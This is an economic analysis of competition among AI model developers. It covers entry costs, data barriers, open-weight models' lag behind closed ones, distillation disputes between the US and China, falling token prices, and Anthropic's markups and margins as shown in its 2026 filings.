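The American start-up Mirendil (2026) announced in November that a single researcher, working with AI agents, had pretrained a coding model from scratch in three and a half months with less than $10 million of compute. The researcher decided which ideas to pursue and which results to trust, and the agents ran the experiments, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026).

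The result is good evidence that someone with the right knowledge can now build a usable model without a large team or cluster. At $2 per chip-hour, $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, a fourteenth of Kaplan's 10^26. In the example above, $10 million would be enough to match a general-purpose frontier model about 21 months after that model's release. A model that only has to write code might match the frontier model's coding sooner.

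It is much weaker evidence about the cost of building a frontier model. Mirendil calls its model competitive but does not claim in its announcement that the model matches the leaders. The $10 million figure excludes salaries and covers pretraining, after which Mirendil trained the model further to produce a version called Fern. Mirendil also sells the agent system that the researcher used, so it has an interest in showing that small teams can do this work.

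However, Mirendil raised $1 billion in November on top of an earlier $200 million, or 120 times the compute bill for its model. Investors could be paying for its agent system rather than its coding model, but the company still expects to need far more money than its first model cost. It also started with know-how that leading developers had paid for, since its founders include researchers who had worked on Google's Gemini models and then at Anthropic, and others who had been at xAI and OpenAI.

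### Is data a barrier?

Chips are alike enough that a newcomer can rent them from several suppliers, but a single company may own data that nobody else has. Regulators at the US Federal Trade Commission worry that this could protect the largest firms. Developers have already used much of the text on the public internet. A growing share of new text there comes from AI models, and training on too much of it can make a new model worse. A company with a popular service collects text, images and ratings from its users that outsiders can't scrape. It could refuse to share this data, buy other firms that hold useful data, or pay publishers for exclusive licences.

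Abbott and Marar, in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, argue that these fears are overstated. Newcomers can scrape public pages, use free datasets, license private ones, buy from data brokers or generate synthetic data with other models. Selling data does not use it up, so owners gain by selling the same archive to both large and small developers. They add that having the right data for a task matters more than volume, and that rivals with better software have repeatedly beaten firms with more data. They also treat the price of data as a capital cost like any other. In their view, it is a barrier only if it harms customers more than rules meant to remove it would.

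The argument about owners' incentives holds only while data is worth about the same to everyone. Suppose four developers would each pay a publisher $20 million for its archive, or $80 million in all. If exclusive use would raise the leader's profit by $100 million because its rivals' models would be worse, the leader can offer $90 million for it and both sides gain. In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the leader outspends its rivals for the same reason. Exclusive deals are therefore most likely for the data that matters most to competition. Abbott and Marar would leave such deals to existing antitrust law, but if a case took three years, developers would release several generations of models before it ended.

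Their argument about capital has a similar gap. They say that capital requirements, including data, do not keep firms out where capital markets work well and uncertainty is low, but uncertainty in AI is high. Their examples of independent developers that raised enough money date from March 2024. By then, Anthropic had raised $5 billion in total, about half of what it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

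Abbott and Marar make a stronger case about user feedback. By their figures, ChatGPT had 61.3% of the AI chatbot market in December 2025, Microsoft's Copilot, which also uses OpenAI's models, had 12.6%, and Google's Gemini had 14.6%. All other chatbots, including Claude, shared the remaining 11.5%. If ordinary users' conversations were decisive, OpenAI should have pulled away from Anthropic, but it did not. Zhang and Zhang's feedback loop therefore looks weak, at least for chatbots.

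The advantage of having user data could be stronger where customers use AI to do long pieces of work. A developer whose agents write software all day can see which changes programmers keep and which they undo. That record is more useful for training than casual conversations, and outsiders can't scrape it. A newcomer can instead pay experts to write difficult tasks with checkable answers, so lacking these records need not keep it out. But the cost of those tasks is fixed and mostly sunk, while an established developer can collect much of the same information from paying customers.

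## Who has entered, caught up or dropped out?

According to the OECD, the number of language-model developers grew from 9 to 47 between January 2024 and April 2026, and the number of models on offer grew from 22 to 453. The average developer offered two or three models at the start of that period and nearly ten by the end. The number of developers on what the OECD calls the economic frontier rose from 2 to 8 over three years, and developers typically stay there for only a few months.

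The OECD redraws this frontier every month from list prices and an index of scores on standard tests. A model is on the frontier if no other model offers at least the same quality for less. Suppose model A scores 80 and costs $10 per million tokens, B scores 60 and costs $1, and C scores 50 and costs $2. A and B are on the frontier, but C is not, because B scores higher and costs less.

A developer can be on the economic frontier because its model is cheap, even though that model may be useless to a customer who needs a more capable one. The eight developers on the economic frontier are therefore not necessarily all building frontier models. The fast turnover is also weaker evidence of competitive pressure than it looks, because a rival that charges one cent less can push a developer off the frontier without taking any of its customers. Revenue would show which newcomers matter, but the OECD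 finds market shares hard to obtain. Based on the available sales figures, the market is about as concentrated as one with five equal firms.

The top position has changed hands often. *The Evolution of Global AI LM Rankings* (2026), a note from the Japanese bank MUFG, counts dozens of changes in three years in rankings based mostly on users' votes. Anthropic ended more than a year of OpenAI leadership in March 2024. Korinek and Vipra noticed that OpenAI repeatedly released an update shortly after a rival took first place, as a developer under pressure would. But the leaders are mostly well-known companies. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's general capabilities index in October 2026, with Google close behind.

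### xAI and the price of a place at the frontier

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 model was in the top three. Korinek and Vipra saw this as an illustration of how contestable the frontier is "for someone willing to spend the requisite amounts". In February 2025 a newer Grok reached first place on the user ranking. Seitz (2025), in *The AI Arms Race*, notes that xAI had trained this model on what was then the world's largest cluster of AI chips.

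xAI's rise shows that neither patents nor secrecy kept a determined outsider away from the frontier. A new company could hire experienced researchers, buy chips and catch up in less than two years. It is much weaker evidence that overcharging would bring in newcomers. Few founders could raise enough money for the world's largest cluster, and Musk had other reasons to enter, having co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. Entry restrains prices when it responds to them. An entrant with personal or strategic motives may arrive when prices are low and stay away when they are high.

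xAI did not stay independent for long, either. It became part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. By August, SpaceX and Meta had both returned to the leading group after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuckerberg claw back into AI race with new model momentum*. Both companies have income from other businesses, so they could pay for another attempt after a disappointing model. A start-up that slipped as far would have had to persuade investors to fund one. The merger itself says little about xAI's finances, because Musk controlled both companies.

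### DeepSeek and Moonshot

Chinese developers have caught up with much less hardware. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

DeepSeek, whose models are open-weight, was the first Chinese company to come close to the leaders. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, averages models' results on four tests for each period, with the best result on each test set to 100. In 2023 Meta's Llama 2, then a leading open-weight model, scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024 DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier.

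Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, has come closer still. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. When Moonshot began selling access in October 2026, the model scored 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, second only to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 58. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53. Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Opus 5.5, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

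Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July because it had run out of compute, Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Releasing the parameters let companies with more chips run K3 for customers Moonshot could not serve, though Moonshot gave up some of the revenue. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, distinguish between controlling the knowledge behind an innovation and controlling the specialised infrastructure a firm needs to profit from it. Moonshot had the knowledge but not the infrastructure. The distinction matters less to the leaders' customers, because K3 limits the leaders' prices whoever runs it, as long as someone has spare chips.

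### New laboratories with nothing to sell

Investors have also funded dozens of new American laboratories. Rojas (2026), in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*, cites one count of more than 40 that have raised over $40 billion since 2024, and a narrower count of 29 that have raised $23 billion. Even the larger sum is less than the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI committed to compute for 2026 alone. Fewer than 35% of the laboratories had anything on sale, so most are still only potential entrants.

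Thinking Machines Lab has got furthest of the new laboratories Rojas describes. It sells a product called Tinker and has launched a model called Inkling, and its annualised revenue had reportedly passed $100 million by September 2026. Safe Superintelligence, which an OpenAI co-founder started in 2024, has released nothing and is reportedly worth $32 billion. Flapping Airplanes, founded in late 2025, has about two dozen staff and no revenue, and raised $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion. It hopes to train models with less data and make fuller use of chips. Jeff Dean, one of Google's best-known engineers, also has a new laboratory, Discovery Loop.

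Under Sutton's theory, a method like the one Flapping Airplanes is looking for would make room for newcomers only if the leaders could not also use it. The laboratory would have to keep the method secret long enough to win customers, which is hard because AI researchers change employers so often.

Incumbents own parts of several of these companies. Google invested in Mirendil's $1 billion round in November and supplies the company with cloud capacity, and Nvidia had invested earlier (Rojas, 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*). Nvidia and GV, an investment arm of Google's parent company, also backed Flapping Airplanes.

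A small stake gives an incumbent little reason to compete less hard against a rival. If Google owned 10% of a laboratory that took $1 billion of profit from it, Google would recover only $100 million through its shares. An incumbent has more influence as a supplier, since a laboratory that depends on one company's cloud has trouble refusing its terms. Mirendil also depends on its rivals' models, because the agent system it uses to build models runs partly on those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Either company could raise its prices or withdraw access.

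### Leaving without going bankrupt

Several early entrants dropped out through licence-and-hire deals, in which a larger company pays to license a start-up's technology and hires its founders and much of its staff, but does not buy the company. The remaining start-up usually turns to other work.

Microsoft did this with Inflection AI in March 2024, reportedly for about $650 million, less than a year after Inflection raised $1.3 billion to build frontier models. Amazon hired the founders of Adept that June. In August Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal with Character.AI, which then stopped training its own large models. The deal brought Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind today's language models, back to Google, which he had left to found Character.AI. He moved to OpenAI 22 months later.

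Each deal removed a company that had been trying to compete with the buyer, but the deals may also encourage entry. Inflection's investors reportedly got back at least what they had put in, so money that looked sunk was partly recoverable. Investors who expect such an exit will risk more on the next start-up, much as an airline will try a new route that it can easily leave. However, an airline leaving a route can sell its plane to many buyers, whereas only a handful of companies, most of them incumbents, would pay hundreds of millions of dollars for an AI research team.

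Competition authorities have tried to treat these deals as mergers. In 2024, Britain's regulator decided that it could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger, then cleared it because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. That reasoning is sound for a single start-up, but regulators who apply it one deal at a time could overlook the combined effect if the leading developers absorbed every promising team while it was still small.

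Other developers gave up training the largest models. Korinek and Vipra listed the Chinese company 01.AI among the close competitors of the leading laboratories in November 2024. Within months its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, had done so, and the company turned to building products on other developers' models. It could keep serving customers because DeepSeek and others were giving their models away. Open-weight models make it easier to enter the market for applications, but they also make it harder to justify paying for a model that is only slightly better than a free one.

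### How far behind are the open-weight models?

An open-weight model restrains the leaders only if it is close enough for customers to consider switching. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

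Other researchers use the same basic idea with different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results from Epoch's general index and from a test of reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* both use tests of hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, combines 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

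| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, best model from any country | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, best American model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Long simulated attacks | just under 7 months |
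| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Secret tests | 8–10 months |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because researchers measure it at different times. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters on November 4, and the lag then grew by a day every day. Its predecessor, K3, was 95 days behind at release and about 195 days behind when K3.1 Pro replaced it about 100 days later. Estimates made just after a release therefore show a smaller lag than those made just before the next one.

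The method is also sensitive to small differences in score, because closed models improve in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 in January, 110 in April and 130 in July. An open-weight model that scores 110 in August is four months behind, because a closed model first reached that score in April. If it scores 111, it is only one month behind, because no closed model reached that score until July.

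The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. Developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, so a model may do better on them than on work it has never seen. The longer lag on secret tests suggests that followers gain more from this than leaders do. If so, Raschka's estimate of three months is too short for a customer with unusual tasks. Raschka adds that the leaders may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the lag behind their internal models may be longer still.

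The lag between open-weight and closed models can vary by field. In hacking, AISI found that it had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months by mid-2026, when the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. But AISI warned that this doesn't show whether followers can repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. A bank choosing a model to find flaws in its software therefore has fewer alternatives than one choosing a model to summarise documents.

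Mozilla's figures support a more optimistic but fragile forecast. The length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, so open models would catch up in about 11 months if those rates held. But according to SemiAnalysis' history, open-weight models have nearly closed the gap before, only for a new generation of closed models to reopen it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will win repetitive, price-sensitive work while closed developers keep a lead elsewhere, perhaps by training on feedback from their own users.

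### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation is one way for a follower to stay close to the leader. The follower sends many requests to a stronger model, records the replies, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the replies include the stronger model's reasoning steps, the follower's model can learn those too. The follower still has to pretrain a model, but it avoids much of the trial and error the leader went through to make its model reason or write code well.

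The replies are cheap compared with the research behind them. Willison's comparison implies a price of $20 per million tokens for output from Claude Opus 5.5, so 10 billion tokens would cost $200,000. A training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million at the rental price assumed earlier. A leader that sells access to its model is therefore also selling part of its research, at a price that doesn't reflect what the research cost.

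In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but say the companies broke the American developers' terms of use and evaded their country restrictions by buying access through middlemen known as "transfer stations", which hid the companies' identities. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, and say DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training costs is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

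OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier in the year, Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July the White House defended open-weight models and ordinary distillation but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

China's commerce ministry replied the day after the advisory. It called distillation a neutral and common practice, said that American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and accused the United States of trying to suppress competition, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The two governments agree that distillation is normal but disagree about whether it becomes theft when the buyer hides its identity and breaks the seller's terms.

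The dates in the advisory raise doubts about how much of these labs' progress distillation explains. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before GPT-5 came out in August and Sonnet 4.5 in late September, so those two models could only have helped with later versions. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 had been public for about five weeks when Moonshot unveiled K3, long enough to influence the last stages of training but probably not the pretraining of such a large model.

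Compute estimates also leave room for explanations other than distillation. According to Epoch AI, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about an eighth of the compute Anthropic had used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than eight months earlier, and Kimi scored slightly higher on Epoch's general index. If better methods cut the compute needed sixfold a year, they would account for a factor of about 3.5 over that time. Distillation could account for the remaining factor of about two, but so could an overestimate of Claude's compute, a mistake Kaplan calls typical. Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Just Security, calls theft by distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. His view fits this evidence better than the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of that progress.

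### Can a follower that copies replace a leader?

A follower that relies on distillation cannot start copying a model until its developer releases it. The follower must then collect replies and train and release its own model, which puts it at least some weeks behind. Leaders can lengthen that delay by hiding their models' reasoning, blocking suspicious accounts or, as the three agencies recommend, subtly altering their replies to suspected copiers. They can also keep their best models for selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, expects abilities that depend on distillation to fade as detection improves.

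A developer that copies leading models can still overtake some of them. The agencies believe that the Chinese companies try to extract the best abilities of each American model. A model that learned coding from one of these and mathematics from another might be better overall than either. Kimi K3.1 Pro's scores above GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon in October are consistent with this, though Moonshot's own research could also explain them. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not score above the best model available.

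A follower can limit a leader's prices without ever taking the lead. If a leader doubled its price, any customer whose work a three-month-old frontier model could do could switch to Kimi, and the leader would keep only those who need the newest abilities. It couldn't keep its price much higher for long, because the follower would offer those abilities too in three months. But if the leaders all slowed their improvement together, a follower that relied on copying would slow down with them, and customers would have no better model to switch to.

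Close followers also reduce the reward for leading. In the earlier example, where leading was worth $8 billion a year, a three-month lead justifies spending at most $2 billion. So far, the leaders have not cut back. Anthropic's spending on compute has roughly quadrupled each year, even though open-weight models lagged by only three to four months on Epoch AI's general index in 2025 and 2026. Either its investors expect the lead to last longer in the work that pays best, or they have not accounted for how quickly it disappears.

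If the United States responded to the accusations by keeping Chinese models out of its market, the best open-weight alternative for American customers would be about six months behind the frontier instead of three. That model would be Ergo, made by Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors.

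## Are AI prices and margins being competed down?

Models that trail the frontier by a few months should limit what the leaders can charge. If they do, prices should fall faster than the cost of answering requests, and markups should shrink. Prices have fallen, but estimates of markups were mostly guesswork until October 2026, when Anthropic, one of the leaders, published its accounts before selling shares to the public. The accounts show that it charges several times what its tokens cost to produce and spends the whole difference on research, staff and other costs.

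### What the price index measures

The OECD's price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The index adjusts for quality, so it tracks the price of a given level of performance rather than the price of a particular model. For example, the cheapest model that scores 60 on standard tests might cost $10 per million tokens. If a new model with the same score costs $2 two years later, the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 80%, even if no developer has cut the price of an existing model.

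The OECD's index combines the per-token prices of models sold through the cloud with test scores from Artificial Analysis. Few customers will have seen their costs fall by exactly the 80% it shows. A large company with a negotiated discount pays less than the list price. A company that always buys the newest frontier model gets a better product each time, but its bill may not fall. If developers train on the test questions, new models look better than they are and the index overstates the fall in prices.

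An 80% fall over 27 months means that prices roughly halved each year. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year, which would cut the cost of a given amount of computing by about 59% over those 27 months. If a model of a given quality also came to need half as much computing per token, the cost per token would have fallen by 80%, and prices could have fallen that far without any change in markups. That halving is a modest assumption, because better methods cut the compute needed to train a model of a given ability about sixfold a year, though savings in training don't carry over fully to inference.

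Even a monopolist passes on part of a fall in its costs. Suppose customers buy 1 − P units at price P, as in Schmalensee's example, but each unit costs c to supply. The monopoly price is then (1 + c)/2. If c falls from 0.60 to 0.10, the price falls 31%, from 0.80 to 0.55, without any competition, and the ratio of price to cost rises from 1.33 to 5.5.

### Cheaper tokens, bigger bills

Companies are spending far more on AI even as tokens get cheaper. *2026* (2026), a report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, puts business spending on AI at $177 billion by September 2026, up from $33 billion a year earlier. Much of the growth comes from agents. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, agents now account for 80% of tokens. Agent traffic there has grown 37-fold since early February, while human traffic has grown fivefold.

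Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. At those prices, an employee's question that takes 1,500 tokens to read and 500 to answer costs 1.6 cents. An agent that reads 2 million tokens of a company's code and writes 50,000 to fix a fault costs $9, before any discount for text it rereads. The agent costs more than 500 times as much, but it does work that might have taken a programmer a morning. A rising bill is therefore not evidence that the developer is overcharging.

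Token prices can also make a cheap model look like better value than it is. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, argues in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) that the model with the most expensive tokens can complete work at the lowest cost. If Opus 5.5 costs $9 per attempt and fixes the fault in 90% of attempts, each success costs $10. A rival might charge a quarter as much per token for a model that uses twice as many tokens and succeeds 40% of the time. Each attempt would then cost $4.50 and each success $11.25, plus the time someone spends finding out which attempts failed.

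Menlo's figures on open-weight models fit this. These models handle 19% of tokens but receive 4% of spending, so the average token from a closed model costs about 5.6 times as much. A year earlier, open-weight models handled 11% of tokens. If their share of spending was already 4%, as Menlo implies, closed tokens then cost only about three times as much. The gap has widened, which we would not expect if open-weight models were pulling down the leaders' prices. It could look wider than it is if the spending figures leave out companies that run open-weight models on their own chips, or if customers of closed models have moved to more expensive versions.

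### Two companies take most of the money

Menlo estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to models, up from 40% a year earlier, while OpenAI's share has risen from 27% to 31% and Google's has fallen from 21% to 9%. Over that year, the market's concentration on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index rose from between 2,800 and 2,900, equivalent to about 3.5 equal firms, to about 4,100, equivalent to 2.5. This sharply reverses the decline in concentration that *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* found for AI inference services as a whole.

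Menlo profits if people believe that Anthropic is winning, so its 55% estimate of Anthropic's share needs a check. According to Sacra, Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was thirteen times that of a year earlier, and 79% of it came from usage-based fees, which are mostly paid by businesses. Menlo's total for business spending grew 5.4-fold, so Anthropic must have gained a good deal of share, even if 55% is too high. The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster* quotes a figure that gives Anthropic and OpenAI 89% of AI start-ups' revenue. This overstates their share of the whole market because it leaves out Google and Meta, but it also points to rising concentration.

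Counting tokens instead of dollars gives a different ranking. In one week of August 2026, OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Tokens better measure who does the routine work, but revenue matters more for who can pay for the next frontier model. By revenue, the market has narrowed to two companies and a distant third.

Most of the movement in shares probably came from new spending going to Anthropic. Google's share fell from 21% to 9%, but that does not mean its customers left. If spending on direct access to models grew as fast as business spending overall, Google's sales would still have more than doubled.

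### How easily can customers leave?

Anthropic's contracts do little to keep its customers from leaving. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, which was less than its sales in the previous three months. It has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years, but so far its sales have grown faster than those commitments. A rival with a better model could therefore bid for most of its business at once.

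Many companies already buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Sacra describes them moving work between the two as new releases change which model is best at a task. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Cursor, a coding tool, built its own model on top of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Customers can also save money without leaving Anthropic, which charges $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1 and $10 for Sonnet 5.5.

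Anthropic reports that its existing customers spend about nine times as much as they did a year earlier. That figure can be high even if customers have shifted much of their spending to rivals. Suppose a company spent $1 million a year ago, all of it with Anthropic, and now spends $9 million with Anthropic and $6 million with OpenAI. Anthropic's measure would show ninefold growth, even though 40% of the company's AI spending now goes to OpenAI.

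Quality seems to affect sales within months. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to several Claude releases that users disliked and a strong new model from OpenAI, though he also mentions claims that customers use less AI in summer. If he is right, falling behind hurt Anthropic quickly but not severely, since 47% is still fast growth for one quarter.

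The evidence on price is thinner. In May, The Information's *Anthropic Flexes Pricing Power as Its Customers Willingly Eat the Cost* described customers putting up with Anthropic's prices. OpenAI then cut its model prices aggressively to attract developers. According to Anthropic's amended prospectus, lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, suggests that competitors' price cuts may be the reason.

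That $600 million is about 3.4% of what Anthropic would otherwise have earned from the same usage. The OECD's index fell by an average of 16% a quarter. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the index also counts improvements in quality, and Anthropic's new models may have been better as well as cheaper. Still, Anthropic's response to a price war was small.

### What Anthropic earns on its tokens

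In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion serving customers. That left 85% of revenue, the same margin Palazzolo gives in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The table adds Anthropic's other costs step by step. The compute total comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

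| Costs counted, January–June 2026 | Amount | Revenue per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $2.4bn | $6.80 |
| All compute and infrastructure | $8.9bn | $1.82 |
| All operating costs except share-based pay and donations | $14.7bn | $1.11 |
| All operating costs | $17.0bn | $0.96 |

The relevant row for market power is the first, which gives a markup of about 6.8. The lower rows show whether the business is profitable.

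By this measure, competition did not reduce Anthropic's margin. Kahn reports that serving costs rose by 135% from the first half of 2025, which implies they were about $1.0 billion in that half. Revenue was $1.16 billion, a markup of about 1.14 times cost. The markup grew sixfold within a year, even as the price of AI of a given quality fell fast. Anthropic may have learned to run its models more cheaply or sold more of its most expensive ones, but in either case it kept most of the benefit.

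Anthropic's markup of 6.8 is about three times what Sutton's theory predicts from its market share if customers spend a fixed total. In that case, the fraction of revenue a firm keeps after marginal costs equals its market share. Anthropic's 55% share would leave it 55 cents of each dollar, for a markup of 2.2, but it kept 85 cents. The theory assumes that customers see the firms' models as interchangeable once they allow for quality and price. The higher markup suggests that either Anthropic's customers don't, or its rivals could not serve them.

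If Anthropic set its price to maximize profit, its margin implies that a 1% price increase would reduce customers' usage by only about 1.17%. Anthropic would earn 1% more on the tokens it still sold and lose 85 cents for every dollar of sales that disappeared, and these two effects cancel when sales fall by about 1.17%. That is a very small response for a product with close rivals. If customers were more sensitive to price, Anthropic could have made more money by charging less.

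### Loyal customers or scarce chips?

Anthropic might not cut its price even if customers would respond strongly, because it may not have had enough chips to serve them. Its $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter cost "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals, according to the amended prospectus quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. It would not have paid that much more if it had idle chips.

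A developer that is short of chips has a lower markup than its accounts suggest. If the last chips Anthropic rents cost twice the average, a markup of 6.8 falls to 3.4. Those chips would have to cost about 4.5 times the average to bring the markup down to 1.5, the level in the earlier example with three equal firms. The prospectus does not give the premium, but 4.5 times the average would be extraordinary.

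Anthropic could also have moved some chips from its own research to paying customers. In the first half of 2026 it used at least $6.5 billion of compute for research and other purposes, 2.7 times what it spent on serving customers. (Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing, but that exceeds the company's whole compute bill, so it probably includes salaries.) Each dollar of compute used to serve customers earned $6.80 on average. Anthropic didn't move the chips, which suggests that it valued the research at least as highly as the extra sales, or that it could have won those sales only by cutting its price for everyone.

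A chip shortage probably explains part of the markup and customers' attachment to Claude the rest. Once more chips arrive, competitors can undercut each other, but customers who prefer one developer's model will keep paying extra for it until a rival builds something they like as much.

### Where the margin goes

High markups did not make Anthropic very profitable. It lost $693 million on its operations in the first half of the year. Excluding share-based pay and donations, it made $1.62 billion, or 10% of revenue, according to Tully. The figures have varied considerably from quarter to quarter.

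| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 72% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating result | −$1.7bn | +$1.0bn | −$0.6bn |
| Operating margin without share-based pay and donations | −12% | 19% | 15% |

Price cuts explain little of the fall in margin in the third quarter. Compute costs rose by ten points as a share of revenue, and lower prices and discounts account for about two of those points. If Anthropic had kept the $600 million it lost to the cuts, compute would have taken 56% of revenue. The $0.6 billion operating loss also includes $2.0 billion that Anthropic set aside to match employees' donations, which is unrelated to competition.

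Spending on research and staff absorbs the margin, roughly as Sutton's theory predicts. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals unless its models help to build better ones. As long as that fear lasts, customers who pay high prices for tokens get a better model the next year in return.

An 85% margin should also attract newcomers, but it may not be enough to cover a newcomer's costs. On the earlier estimate, a final training run that keeps a developer six months behind the frontier costs about 18% as much as the leader's. If the same fraction applied to all of Anthropic's $6.5 billion of non-serving compute, a follower would spend $1.2 billion every six months. If it sold tokens at half Anthropic's price and produced them at the same cost, it would have to sell about a fifth as many tokens as Anthropic to cover that compute, and more to cover salaries. An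 entrant with a fiftieth of Anthropic's customers would lose heavily even though it sold each token for more than three times what it cost to produce.

Shareholders seem to expect the leaders to keep more of the margin in future. Sacra puts Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion and its annualised revenue at $80 billion. A 5% return on $1.5 trillion is $75 billion a year, nearly all of today's revenue. At a 20% profit margin, Anthropic would need $375 billion in revenue to earn that return. It could do so through rapid growth without raising prices, but not if competitors push its margin after research costs back to zero.

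### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI was much further from covering its costs. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, cites OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron published and the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. It spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic spent about $2.10 that year, according to Epoch AI's figures.

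A loss on that scale is compatible with almost any markup. OpenAI gives away much of its product, and ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users by August 2026. The cost of serving free users could hide a large margin on paying ones. The loss does show that users as a group were getting more than they paid for, with investors covering the difference. Some of that subsidy may reflect competition for customers who will be worth more later. If so, the low price will last only as long as investors keep covering the losses.

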